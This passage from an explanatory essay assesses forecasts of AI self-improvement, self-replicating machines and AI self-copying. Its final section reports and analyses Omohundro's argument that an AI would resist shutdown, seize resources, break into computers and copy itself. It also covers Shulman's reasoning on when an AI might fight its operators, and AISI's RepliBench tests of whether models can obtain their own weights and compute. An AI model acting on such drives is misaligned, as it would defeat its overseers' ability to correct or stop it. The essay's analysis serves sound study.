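This explains why progress would be unlikely to stop at human level, but not how fast it would be beyond that point. Muehlhauser and Salamon gave no number for the speed. Their forecast is too vague to be proven wrong soon, since almost any probability from 20% to 80% could count as "substantial".

In a 2011 interview, Alexander Kruel asked Shane Legg for the chance that a human-level AI would make itself massively superhuman within hours, days or five years. Legg gave no number, but he thought it more likely that the people who understood the machine would first scale it up to something significantly beyond human level, and that it would probably start improving itself after that. He wrote that this second stage "could be very fast, could be impossible", because even ideal algorithms might gain less and less from extra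 computing power.

### One equation for the disagreement

A simple equation captures most of the dispute:

dI/dt = c·I^k

Here I is the AI systems' ability, and dI/dt is how fast it grows. The constant c covers everything else that affects progress, such as computing power and human researchers. The exponent k measures how strongly greater ability speeds up further improvement.

Suppose that I starts at 1 and c is 0.5 per year, so that ability initially grows at a rate of 50% a year whatever k is. With k = 1/2, the solution is I = (1 + t/4)², where t is the time in years, and each doubling takes longer than the last. With k = 1, it is I = e^(t/2), which is exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. With k = 2, it is I = 1/(1 − t/2), and each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

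| k | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.7 years | 8.6 years | 122 years |
| 1 | 1.4 years | 4.6 years | 13.8 years |
| 2 | 1.0 year | 1.8 years | just under 2 years |

For any k above 1, the formula gives infinite ability at a finite date. When k is 2, that date is two years from the start. In reality c would fall long before then, because researchers would run short of chips, electricity or time for experiments. The important question is how far ability would rise before c fell.

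Yudkowsky expected k to be above 1 within a single project. Solomonoff's ever-shorter doublings correspond to k = 2. Chalmers's proportionality thesis gives k = 1, which is exponential growth, if each generation of machines takes the same time to design the next. Growth is also exponential within each of Hanson's economic eras, but c increases suddenly when a new era starts. Legg's worry about ideal algorithms amounts to a worry that k might be far below 1.

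Early evidence is hard to use because the times for the first doubling, shown in the table's first column, differ by about eight months, while the times for a thousandfold gain differ by 120 years. Changes in c can also mislead. If a company hires more people or buys more computers each year, progress can accelerate even when AI contributes nothing.

The value of k also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, which has no natural unit. If I grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly. A steady yearly rise on a benchmark index could therefore mean k = 0 if each point adds a fixed amount to I, or k = 1 if each point multiplies I by a fixed factor.

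In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026, Epoch AI fitted several curves, including a straight line and one that heads for infinity, to four measures of AI ability. It then compared how well each curve predicted data held back from the fit. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique of that kind raises c, but it does not show that AI was speeding up its own development.

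### What METR found at Anthropic

Evidence about the feedback has to come from inside an AI company, and the best so far is METR's report of 5 November 2026. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

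METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Zvi quotes METR's main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the feedback in Good's argument). Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's team had some disagreements about the evidence.

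The main public measurement comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny adds that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it varied its method, and that it got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. METR suggested that the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

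METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that the speed-up did not come from Anthropic increasing its training computing faster than before. That removes the most obvious alternative explanation but doesn't show how much AI contributed, and METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. To an outside observer, a larger staff, better training data or one lucky discovery could each look like AI speeding up its own development.

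Employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, those using Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees had answered with little thought. A gain in one person's productivity also doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

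METR (2026) had worked through part of that difference in a July note. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code, a standard formula from economics implies that each is about 2.8 times as productive (8 to the power of one half). The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. It falls further if AI writes longer programs for the same purpose, or programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

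More productive researchers may still have to wait for computers. If experiments take up half the length of a project and AI can't shorten them, doing everything else instantly would only double the pace. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to estimate from the records of four AI companies whether extra research labour can make up for scarce computing, but two versions of their model gave opposite answers. Whether it can is probably the most important unknown in the argument. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in computing, data or ideas in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its understanding had changed several times during the assessment.

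Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

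That is a reasonable defence, but Anthropic also had a commercial interest in what the public learned, because it was about to sell shares on the stock market. The public version of its August risk report had also been less informative than the private one, and Brinsa (2026) contrasts the two in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at "not yet" a factor of two. In the private one, it gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

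In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A speed-up due to AI seems likely, but its size is very uncertain. A factor of two is METR's informed judgement, and outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

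### The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, revised its forecast dates five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it translated METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Assigning AI 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives a similar figure, 2 to the power of 0.8, or 1.74. The group calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence follows within months.

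All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this roughly as an AI that a company would dismiss all its human researchers to keep. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who then expected the fastest progress, gave the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

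Several methods led them to similar dates. If research judgement keeps improving at its recent rate, the superhuman researcher arrives by the end of 2027, even without further acceleration. They also got late 2027 by extending a chart from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which shows the share of research work that Claude leads under human supervision rising from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Extending employees' own estimates of their productivity gives mid-2028.

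These results agree less strongly than they seem to, because much of the underlying data comes from Anthropic, which used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. If Anthropic's employees overestimate how much AI helps them, or if the easiest research tasks were automated first, several of the extrapolations will be too early for the same reason.

The group's most elaborate method has another weakness. Lifland and colleagues took the simulated futures from their existing model and kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In these futures, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. But before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large. Such an unlikely result may mean that the model is wrong, and the few futures that match the November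 figure may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues admit that the model failed and that they don't yet know why.

In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal made a similar objection to the group's model for *AI 2027*, saying that its curve went to infinity at a date that depended surprisingly little on how capable current AI was. The group later replaced that model. Any forecast with a k above 1 is open to the same objection, because the formula guarantees that the curve goes to infinity and the data only affect when.

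Well-informed people had also expected much less from 2026. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one. Their surprise is a good reason to take shorter forecasts seriously, but it doesn't justify settling on 2027. The AI Futures Project moved its dates by more than a year in under three months, and another surprise could move them back.

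### Which early forecast 2026 resembles

Legg's prediction fits best so far. A team of people is using AI to build better AI, and Zvi quotes METR's finding that the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance, with only "some signs" that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. According to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. But Legg was describing what people would do after reaching human-level AI, and AI began helping before that point.

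Hanson was right that no project would suddenly pull far ahead of the others. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have models of broadly similar ability, and each depends on outside suppliers for chips and on thousands of paying customers. But AI research has sped up far more than the economy. World output still grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over 20 years, and the figures show no sign yet that Hanson's new era has begun.

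Yudkowsky's scenario of a small project with a self-improving program has not occurred, and the largest AI companies now need billions of dollars of equipment to make progress. The mechanism he proposed has more support. If each point on Anthropic's index represents a fixed percentage gain in ability, the index's steady earlier growth corresponds to k = 1, and the later doubling of its growth rate could come from a rise in either k or c. At METR's lowest estimate, 1.1, growth would be almost indistinguishable from steady growth.

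The early forecasters disagreed most about what happens once people are no longer needed, and none of this evidence tests that. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains far behind them in choosing goals. METR's doubled rate also applies only to well-specified tasks. As long as people choose the direction of research, their judgement could limit the pace, however fast AI does the rest. If AI gains that judgement, this limit will disappear, and progress could accelerate sharply or could slow down at the next limit, such as computing power for experiments.

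AI companies might slow development before the forecasts can be tested. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. A real slowdown would be the obstacle Chalmers thought most likely. It would also mean that the condition on the AI Futures Project's forecast was not met, so the lack of a superhuman researcher in 2027 would not show that the forecast was wrong.

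## Self-replicating physical machines

Forecasters around 2010 expected runaway growth from hardware as well as software. If a machine can build a working copy of itself, and each copy can do the same, one machine becomes more than a million after 20 rounds of doubling. Ray Kurzweil, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler and a group of NASA engineers all based forecasts on this arithmetic. Living cells have copied themselves from raw materials for billions of years, but nobody has yet built a machine that can.

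### Von Neumann's scheme and closure

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what such a machine must contain. There seems to be a paradox, because a machine that builds itself needs a complete plan of itself, which must include a plan of the plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this with four components:

- **Constructor.** It builds whatever the instructions describe.
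- **Copier.** It duplicates the instructions without interpreting them.
- **Controller.** It runs the constructor and the copier in the right order.
- **Instructions.** They describe the constructor, copier and controller, but not themselves.

The controller first has the constructor build a new constructor, copier and controller. The copier then copies the instructions, and the controller puts the copy into the new machine and starts it. The instructions don't need to include a description of themselves, because the machine first follows them and then copies them as text. Biologists later found that cells work in much the same way. Ribosomes build proteins according to genetic instructions, while other molecules copy the DNA that carries those instructions.

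Von Neumann proved that a machine could in principle copy itself, using an imaginary machine on a grid of squares that never had to obtain parts. A real machine does, so its ability to replicate depends on closure, the share of its own parts, energy and instructions that it can supply without outside help. If each machine weighs 20 kg and can make half its own mass, 1,000 copies need 10 tonnes of finished parts from outside, and a million copies need 10,000 tonnes. The machines can therefore multiply only as fast as an ordinary factory increases its output of the parts they can't make.

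If the machine could make 94% of its mass, 1,000 copies would need only 1.2 tonnes of supplied parts. But the remaining 6% would probably include the motors and computer chips, which are much harder to make than brackets and gears.

### Drexler's assemblers and Smalley's objection

Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described assemblers, molecular-scale devices that would build almost anything, including more assemblers, by guiding chemical reactions. He considered them inevitable and warned that replicating ones could threaten life on Earth. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley disagreed. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes his 2001 verdict that "self-replicating, mechanical nanobots are simply not possible in our world".

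Smalley had two objections to molecular assemblers. To control a reaction, an assembler would have to hold every atom taking part, but its fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit in the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would bond to a finger and stay attached. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that these objections apply to building things molecule by molecule, not to self-replication in general.

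*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the letters in which the two men debated assemblers. Drexler replied that he had never proposed using fingers. He said an assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours, and that enzymes and ribosomes already did precise chemistry without fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water can't produce a silicon crystal, steel or most other materials of modern technology. He said Drexler had to explain what chemistry an assembler would use without water.

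Drexler then described a small factory in which conveyors and positioning arms, rather than enzymes or roaming robots, would bring molecules together under computer control. Keeping molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions, and he calculated that the intended ones could happen about a million times a second. The factory could also build more factories. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. He expected only a "very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably.

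This last objection was Smalley's best, because only experiments could answer it and Drexler had only calculations. But it did not show that assemblers were impossible. Smalley was wrong to treat Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a tacit admission that none existed.

### The roadmap, the nanofactory and the nanorobots

Drexler helped lead the first large attempt to plan a route to productive nanosystems, molecular-scale machines that build products with every atom in its intended place. The resulting roadmap, Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Productive Nanosystems* (2007), followed workshops at three American national laboratories. Its summary describes three "horizons" without dating them and reports that experts strongly disagreed about the speed of progress.

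The first horizon included three-dimensional DNA frameworks with 1,000 separate attachment points. Researchers have largely reached that level. In 2012 a Harvard team built more than 100 different shapes from a block of 1,000 DNA units, and in 2022 South Korea approved a Covid vaccine based on a computer-designed protein particle. The second horizon included artificial productive nanosystems that work in liquid. Chemists in Manchester took a small step towards this in 2013 with a molecular machine that joined amino acids in a set order, but it took hours to add each one, while a bacterial ribosome adds more than ten a second. The third horizon, general manufacturing by such machines, has not begun.

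The roadmap's only dated prediction was that Moore's law would require atomic precision "probably in the next 15 years or less", that is, by 2022. This was wrong, because chip makers kept shrinking their circuits by printing finer patterns with ultraviolet light and changing the shape of the transistor.

One of the roadmap's two routes started from biological molecules, and the other from microscopes whose fine tips can move single atoms (Lewis 2009). Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle chose a version of the second for their Nanofactory Collaboration, which aimed to design a desktop factory that would turn simple gases into diamond-like products. They thought it might produce medical nanorobots "perhaps by the 2020s". They listed four necessary abilities: building diamond by pressing molecules into place, assembling the resulting parts, running millions of assembly lines at once, and designing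 molecular machinery. By 2007 they had simulated 65 reaction sequences and nine tools that would, in theory, be enough to make diamond and the tools themselves.

The collaboration had very little money. It valued the time and equipment that members contributed at about $0.2 million a year until 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010. Freitas and Merkle hoped that a first successful experiment would attract far more money. In a 2006 review, America's National Research Council had called for experiments because it found no results from which to predict how fast or reliable such manufacturing would be.

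Kurzweil (2003) sided with Drexler in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicting that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty, clean up the environment and overcome disease. In *The Singularity Is Near* he expected nanorobots in the bloodstream during the same decade, but in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he forecast them for the 2030s. The original forecast will almost certainly fail, although the 2020s have three years left. Each of the medical nanorobots that Freitas designed would contain many billions of precisely positioned atoms, and as of 2026 the record for building with carbon in this way was 18 atoms.

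### Eighteen carbon atoms

That record belongs to CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. According to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, the company began as Nanofactory Corporation, which a Canadian banknote printer bought in 2017. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) has 47 authors, including Freitas and Merkle.

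CBN Nano reverses the usual arrangement of a scanning tunnelling microscope, which passes a fine needle over a flat surface and measures the tiny current between them. In the company's version, a flat silicon chip moves above tool molecules that stand upright on a surface. Each molecule acts as the needle that images the chip and also carries two carbon atoms under a cap of iodine. In December 2025, the company described this microscope and how it had used it to pull single hydrogen atoms off the chip.

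To place carbon, the operators use a voltage pulse to remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip, leaving two reactive silicon atoms. They then raise the voltage over a different spot to knock the iodine off the tool and expose the carbon pair. Next they line up the tool with the reactive site, switch off the voltage and repeatedly bring the two together, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper each time and checking the image in between. Once the carbon has bonded to the chip, pulling back breaks its bond with the tool. All of this happens at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

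Cowie and colleagues built a pattern of eight carbon atoms in four steps and repeated each step many times to measure how often it worked.

| Step | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Place a pair of carbon atoms | 197 | 184 (93%) |
| Place a second pair beside it | 73 | 71 (97%) |
| Lengthen one pair into a chain of four | 49 | 45 (92%) |
| Lengthen the other pair | 32 | 27 (84%) |

These rates imply about a 70% chance of completing all four steps without an error. The largest structure was an X of nine pairs.

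Smalley thought that most such reactions would go wrong without something like an enzyme in a liquid. He was mistaken about these reactions. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* concludes that the company's work has begun to answer whether mechanical control of chemistry works outside biology, which seems fair. The main reservation is that the results come from a preprint by a company with a commercial interest in them, so it would help if an independent laboratory repeated them. Smalley's list is also still short. It now contains the removal of a few kinds of atom, the placing of carbon pairs and one way of extending them.

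A nanofactory is a very long way off. Lewis describes a 2003 design whose smallest parts are diamond blocks 10 nanometres across, each with about 176,000 atoms. Building one block from carbon pairs would take 88,000 placements. For an even chance of a flawless block, no more than about one placement in 127,000 could fail, whereas the first step in the table has a failure rate of one in 15. At one pair a minute, a block would take two months, and the design needs 8,000 such blocks for a single unit. CBN Nano's method also has practically no closure, because chemists make the tool molecules by ordinary chemistry and each one delivers a single carbon pair.

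### RepRap

Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, designed RepRap, a 3D printer that builds objects from layers of melted plastic and can print many of its own parts. Bowyer (2006) wrote in *The Self-replicating Rapid Prototyper* that a successful machine would be an example of von Neumann's universal constructor. In May 2008 a RepRap made a complete set of the printed parts for a second machine, which then printed a part for a third. People bought the other parts and did the assembly.

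The project's website, RepRap, says the printer can make 70% of its own parts. A thesis on the first version, *Towards a self manufacturing rapid prototyping machine*, estimated that the printer could make 67% of its parts in the near future and 94% later, once it had print heads for resin, metal alloy and flexible plastic. It would be able to make motors, heating elements and some electronics only in the "far-future". These percentages are based on the number of parts, so a plastic bracket counts as much as a motor.

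The thesis predicted that RepRap would multiply geometrically, like a living thing, and at first it seemed to. Jones, Haufe and colleagues estimated in *RepRap* (2011) that there were about 4,500 machines after two and a half years. If there was one machine at the start, the number doubled about every eleven weeks. At that rate, there would have been a RepRap for every person on Earth by about 2015. According to Hackaday's *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (2016), the original plan was for everyone to have one soon.

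Factories took over printer production instead. Hackaday reports that only a tiny proportion of RepRap owners printed another printer, because a mass-produced machine based on the same design cost much less than printing one and buying the remaining parts. A factory moulds each bracket in under a minute and buys motors by the thousand, while an owner needs days to print a set of brackets and then pays retail prices for four or five motors.

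This also explains why the share of parts that RepRaps made for themselves levelled off. The team had shown in experiments that a RepRap could print electric circuits, but a bought circuit board was cheap and worked better, so few owners had reason to print their own. Some designers replaced printed parts with metal ones to make the machine stiffer. Self-copying survived mainly where it made commercial sense. Prusa Research, a Czech manufacturer, has printed plastic parts for its products on hundreds of its own printers, with staff doing the assembly.

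Bowyer's other aim, cheap 3D printing, has been met. *Print your own* (2010) compared the cost of a RepRap to that of a high-end mobile phone, and by the early 2020s buyers could get a better factory-made printer for around $200. The expiry of an important patent in 2009 helped, but many of the cheap machines descend from RepRap's free designs. The forecast was therefore right that people would gain access to 3D printers, but wrong that the printers would spread exponentially by copying themselves.

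### A lunar industry that builds itself

In 2012 four scientists and engineers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center proposed sending a small set of machines to the Moon, where they would grow into a complete robotic industry. They set out the plan in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016). A 1980 NASA study had imagined landing a 100-tonne factory that could copy itself. Metzger and colleagues instead wanted to start with about 7.7 tonnes of equipment that could not copy itself, and have each generation of machines build a more capable one.

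The first generation has five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar-cell maker, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. People on Earth operate the robots by remote control until the robots can work alone. The second generation is cruder than the first because machines made from impure lunar metal have to be 2.5 times as heavy. Quality improves in later generations.

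| Generation | New products | Electronics made on the Moon | Robots' intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gases, water, crude metals, solar cells | None | Insect |
| 2 | Plastics and rubber | Simple components | Lizard |
| 3 | More chemicals, simple fabrics | 90% | Lizard |
| 4 | Layered materials, chip-making machines | 95% | Mouse |
| 5 | Computer chips, robots for the asteroid belt | 99% | Mouse |
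| 6 | Everything the industry needs | 100% | Monkey |

In the slower version of the plan, rockets land 12 tonnes over about 20 years, and the Moon ends up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. In the faster version, they land 41 tonnes, and the industry reaches as much as 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. The totals differ so much because the growth is exponential.

The first set's printers would produce 4 kg of parts an hour. Working 70% of the time, they would need about four months to produce the set's own mass, or nearly ten months counting the extra weight of crude metal. But commercial printers of the time were three to five times slower than the plan assumed, and at that speed a generation could last ten years. Metzger and colleagues hoped to compensate by casting many parts in moulds.

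The plan also shows why closure matters. If lunar industry makes everything except its chips, the mass of chips shipped from Earth must grow as fast as the industry does, and within a few decades the launches become unaffordable. Full closure therefore requires making chips on the Moon. The most advanced chip-printing machines on Earth weigh about 180 tonnes each, more than the whole factory in the 1980 study. The lunar versions would make much simpler chips, but they would still need very pure materials and dust-free rooms on a very dusty surface.

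Nobody has started the 20-year plan, so the forecast has not failed. Some of its assumptions have held up. Metzger and colleagues expected SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket to cut the cost of reaching orbit to between $1,500 and $2,400 per kilogram, and its advertised price has been near the bottom of that range since its first flight in 2018. The machinery has progressed slowly. The plan's first gas plant is supposed to make 1.8 kg an hour. The first experiment to extract oxygen on another planet, aboard NASA's *Perseverance* rover, made a total of 122 grams on Mars between 2021 and 2023. In March 2025, a lander carrying a NASA drill to look for ice near the Moon's south pole fell on its side. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) had already allowed "several decades" for a similar plan.

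Metzger and colleagues followed Hans Moravec in forecasting robot intelligence. He expected robots to identify objects by 2020, learn from reward by 2030, understand the intentions of others by 2040 and reason abstractly only by 2050. Abstract reasoning has come decades early, at least in software. But the lunar plan mostly needs robots that can screw parts together and repair a jammed excavator, and Rodney Brooks's sceptical predictions have been most accurate about this ability.

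### Synthetic cells and xenobots

Living cells are already self-replicating machines, so biologists were trying to build or redesign one. In 2007 the Associated Press reported that experts expected someone to create life from scratch within three to ten years. In May 2010 the geneticist Craig Venter announced a bacterium "whose parent is a computer".

His team had started from a digital record of the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects goats. They ordered more than 1,000 short pieces of synthetic DNA, used yeast to join them into a genome of 1.08 million letters, and transplanted it into a cell of a related species. The cell began making the proteins that the new genome specified, and it grew and divided.

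In von Neumann's terms, Venter had put chemically made instructions into an existing constructor. The first cell's membrane, ribosomes and thousands of other molecules came from a living bacterium, and the genome was a copy of a natural one apart from some deletions and "watermarks". There is still some basis for calling the result artificial life, because each division halves the share of original material. After 30 divisions only about a billionth is left, and the synthetic genome has directed the making of almost everything else. The experiment showed that chemically made instructions are enough to run an existing cell, but it did not show that anyone can build the cell itself.

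It also didn't show that anyone understood the genome's instructions. In 2016 the same institute cut the genome down to 473 genes, fewer than in any known natural bacterium that can grow by itself in the laboratory. The scientists did not know what 149 of those genes did. The cells divided into odd shapes and sizes, and in 2021 researchers found that normal division required restoring seven genes.

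Xenobots are clumps of a few thousand frog cells that swim by beating tiny hairs. In 2021 researchers at Tufts University, the University of Vermont and Harvard put some in a dish with loose frog stem cells. As the clumps swam, they pushed the loose cells into piles, and within about five days the larger piles grew into new swimming clumps. The process usually died out after a generation or two. The researchers then used an evolutionary search program to find a C-shaped body that gathers cells better, which extended the process to as many as four generations.

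News reports described the xenobots as living robots that reproduce, which is true in a narrow sense. They assemble copies from existing cells, all supplied by the researchers. They can't make new cells, so they produce a smaller share of their own parts than the RepRap 3D printer does.

Other teams are trying to build a cell from purified molecules. Since 2001 they have been able to make proteins from DNA in a test tube, using a mixture of ribosomes, several dozen proteins and smaller ingredients. A group in Delft enclosed this mixture in fatty bubbles with DNA that encoded its own copying machinery, and reported in 2024 that such DNA could evolve over repeated rounds of copying. The researchers still had to supply fresh ribosomes and proteins. Making new ribosomes inside the bubble is probably the hardest step, since each contains more than 50 different proteins and three long strands of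 RNA. By 2025 nobody had assembled purified molecules into a self-sustaining cell that could copy its DNA, grow and divide. The 2007 forecast was therefore wrong if "from scratch" is taken literally, although Venter's cell arrived at the early end of the forecast range.

### Why AI moved ahead

The forecasts of physical self-replication have done much worse than those of AI, and lack of money is only part of the reason. CBN Nano's results suggest that Freitas and Merkle were right to want a bigger team, and with one they might have placed their first carbon atoms ten years sooner. But even a well-staffed company took about nine years to start on the first of their four abilities, so extra money in 2007 would probably not have put nanorobots in anyone's bloodstream by the 2020s.

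A more important difference is that AI developers found one method that improves many abilities together, training larger networks on more data, while builders of physical replicators have no similar method. Learning to place carbon on silicon doesn't help anyone refine lunar aluminium or wind a motor, and a machine that makes 94% of its parts needs further inventions to make the remaining 6%.

Companies could also sell language models that made frequent mistakes and use the money to train better ones. A 3D printer that makes half its own parts has no such advantage over a factory-made one, because customers want a cheap printer and don't care where its parts were made. A machine that could make all its own parts would be very valuable on the Moon, where every kilogram brought from Earth is expensive, but there are no customers there yet.

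Finally, software is much quicker to copy and test than machinery. Metzger and colleagues' first lunar machines would need most of a year to make their own replacements. Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to improve exponentially, as computing had. The cost of reading DNA did fall that way, but nobody has found a comparable trend in the number of atoms a machine can put in the right place. AI may speed up the design work, as it already has for proteins, but people will still have to do most of the building and testing until robots are much more dexterous.

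## AI systems that copy themselves

Software can copy itself without intelligence and without making parts, as a physical replicator must. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a student's experiment, copied itself onto several thousand computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. Forecasters around 2010 were thinking of a program that did not yet exist, one that could work out on its own how to set up a copy on an unfamiliar machine and would have a reason to do so.

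Forecasters around 2010 made two predictions about copying AI that are easy to confuse. The first was that people who owned a working AI could cheaply run many copies of it, which they now do. The second was that AI would copy itself without a person doing it, and nearly all the evidence for that comes from tests.

### Omohundro's chess robot

In March 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro told a conference on artificial general intelligence in Memphis that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. The published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), describes a robot that resists being turned off, takes resources, breaks into other machines and copies itself.

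Omohundro starts by defining an intelligent system as one that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal. A robot built only to win at chess therefore has a reason to stay on, because it cannot win games while switched off, even though nobody programmed it to value survival. It also has a reason to acquire computers, because more computing power would help it play better. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal and any design. In the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) called these tendencies drives, which "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

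The robot's drive to copy itself is less certain than its drive to stay on. Copies help if its goal is for as many games as possible to be won, but a copy's wins may not count if its goal is to win games itself. Omohundro later wrote that whether the robot would copy itself depended on how its designers formulated the goal.

In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010), Carl Shulman questioned how far the argument applied to AI that might lose a conflict with people. He argued that such an AI has less motive to fight, because it must weigh conflict against cooperation. If success is worth 100 to an AI, failure 0 and continued cooperation 40, conflict is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 40%. An AI that expects its operators to find and delete its copies has a similar reason not to make any.

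Omohundro's argument applies only to systems that can predict the effects of their actions on the world, including on themselves. Chess programs have been far better than any human for about two decades, and none has resisted being shut down. This doesn't refute his argument, because these programs represent only the board and not the computer they run on.

Omohundro gave no date or probability, so nobody can give his forecast a Brier score. The words "unless explicitly counteracted" also make it hard to refute. If a powerful AI leaves other computers alone, a defender can say its training counteracted the drive. It is more useful to check whether AI systems copy themselves without being asked, and whether they do it more often as they become more capable.

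### Cheap copies

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, put the cost of raising an American child to the age of 18 at $216,000 to $252,000, while a copy of a digital mind would cost only the hardware to run it. Muehlhauser and Salamon also described this advantage of copying. Sotala expected digital minds within "decades to centuries", a range too broad to score.

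He also estimated how many copies a mind could run if it took over other people's computers as successfully as the best criminals of the time. His figures seem to combine as follows. The largest criminal network he cited had 350,000 computers. Home computers in a volunteer science project averaged about 3.4 billion calculations per second, and he assumed that future ones would be 100 times faster. If a mind needs 10^13 calculations per second, the number of copies is

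350,000 × 3.4 × 10^11 / 10^13 ≈ 12,000

Sotala underestimated the speed of future computers but left out memory. Even at 32-bit precision, the graphics card used earlier to test Kurzweil's forecast is more than five times as fast as Sotala thought a whole mind would need. But it has only 16 gigabytes of memory, and a model with 70 billion weights takes up 35 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight. The most capable models need several data-centre chips linked together. A network of 350,000 home computers could therefore run many small models, but would be very poorly suited to running a leading one.

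Owners of AI systems now copy them routinely, though people rarely call this replication. AI companies load the same model onto many chips to serve their customers. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes programming tools, described running hundreds of agents at once on a single software project. Extra workers are even cheaper than Sotala assumed, because one loaded copy of a model can serve many agents at the same time.

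Sotala was right about the cost of copying, but the economic consequences are still uncertain. He cited Robin Hanson's argument that employers would keep copying the cheapest capable mind until its wage fell to the cost of its hardware. That requires machines that can replace workers, and the agents of 2026 still fail at too much ordinary work to have done so across the economy.

### Measuring the parts

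The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published the RepliBench benchmark in April 2025. It divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining computing power, obtaining the model's weights, getting a copy running on a new computer, and keeping it running. Some tasks also test whether a model can raise or handle the money it would need. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task groups. The scoring was generous, because one success in ten tries counted as a pass.

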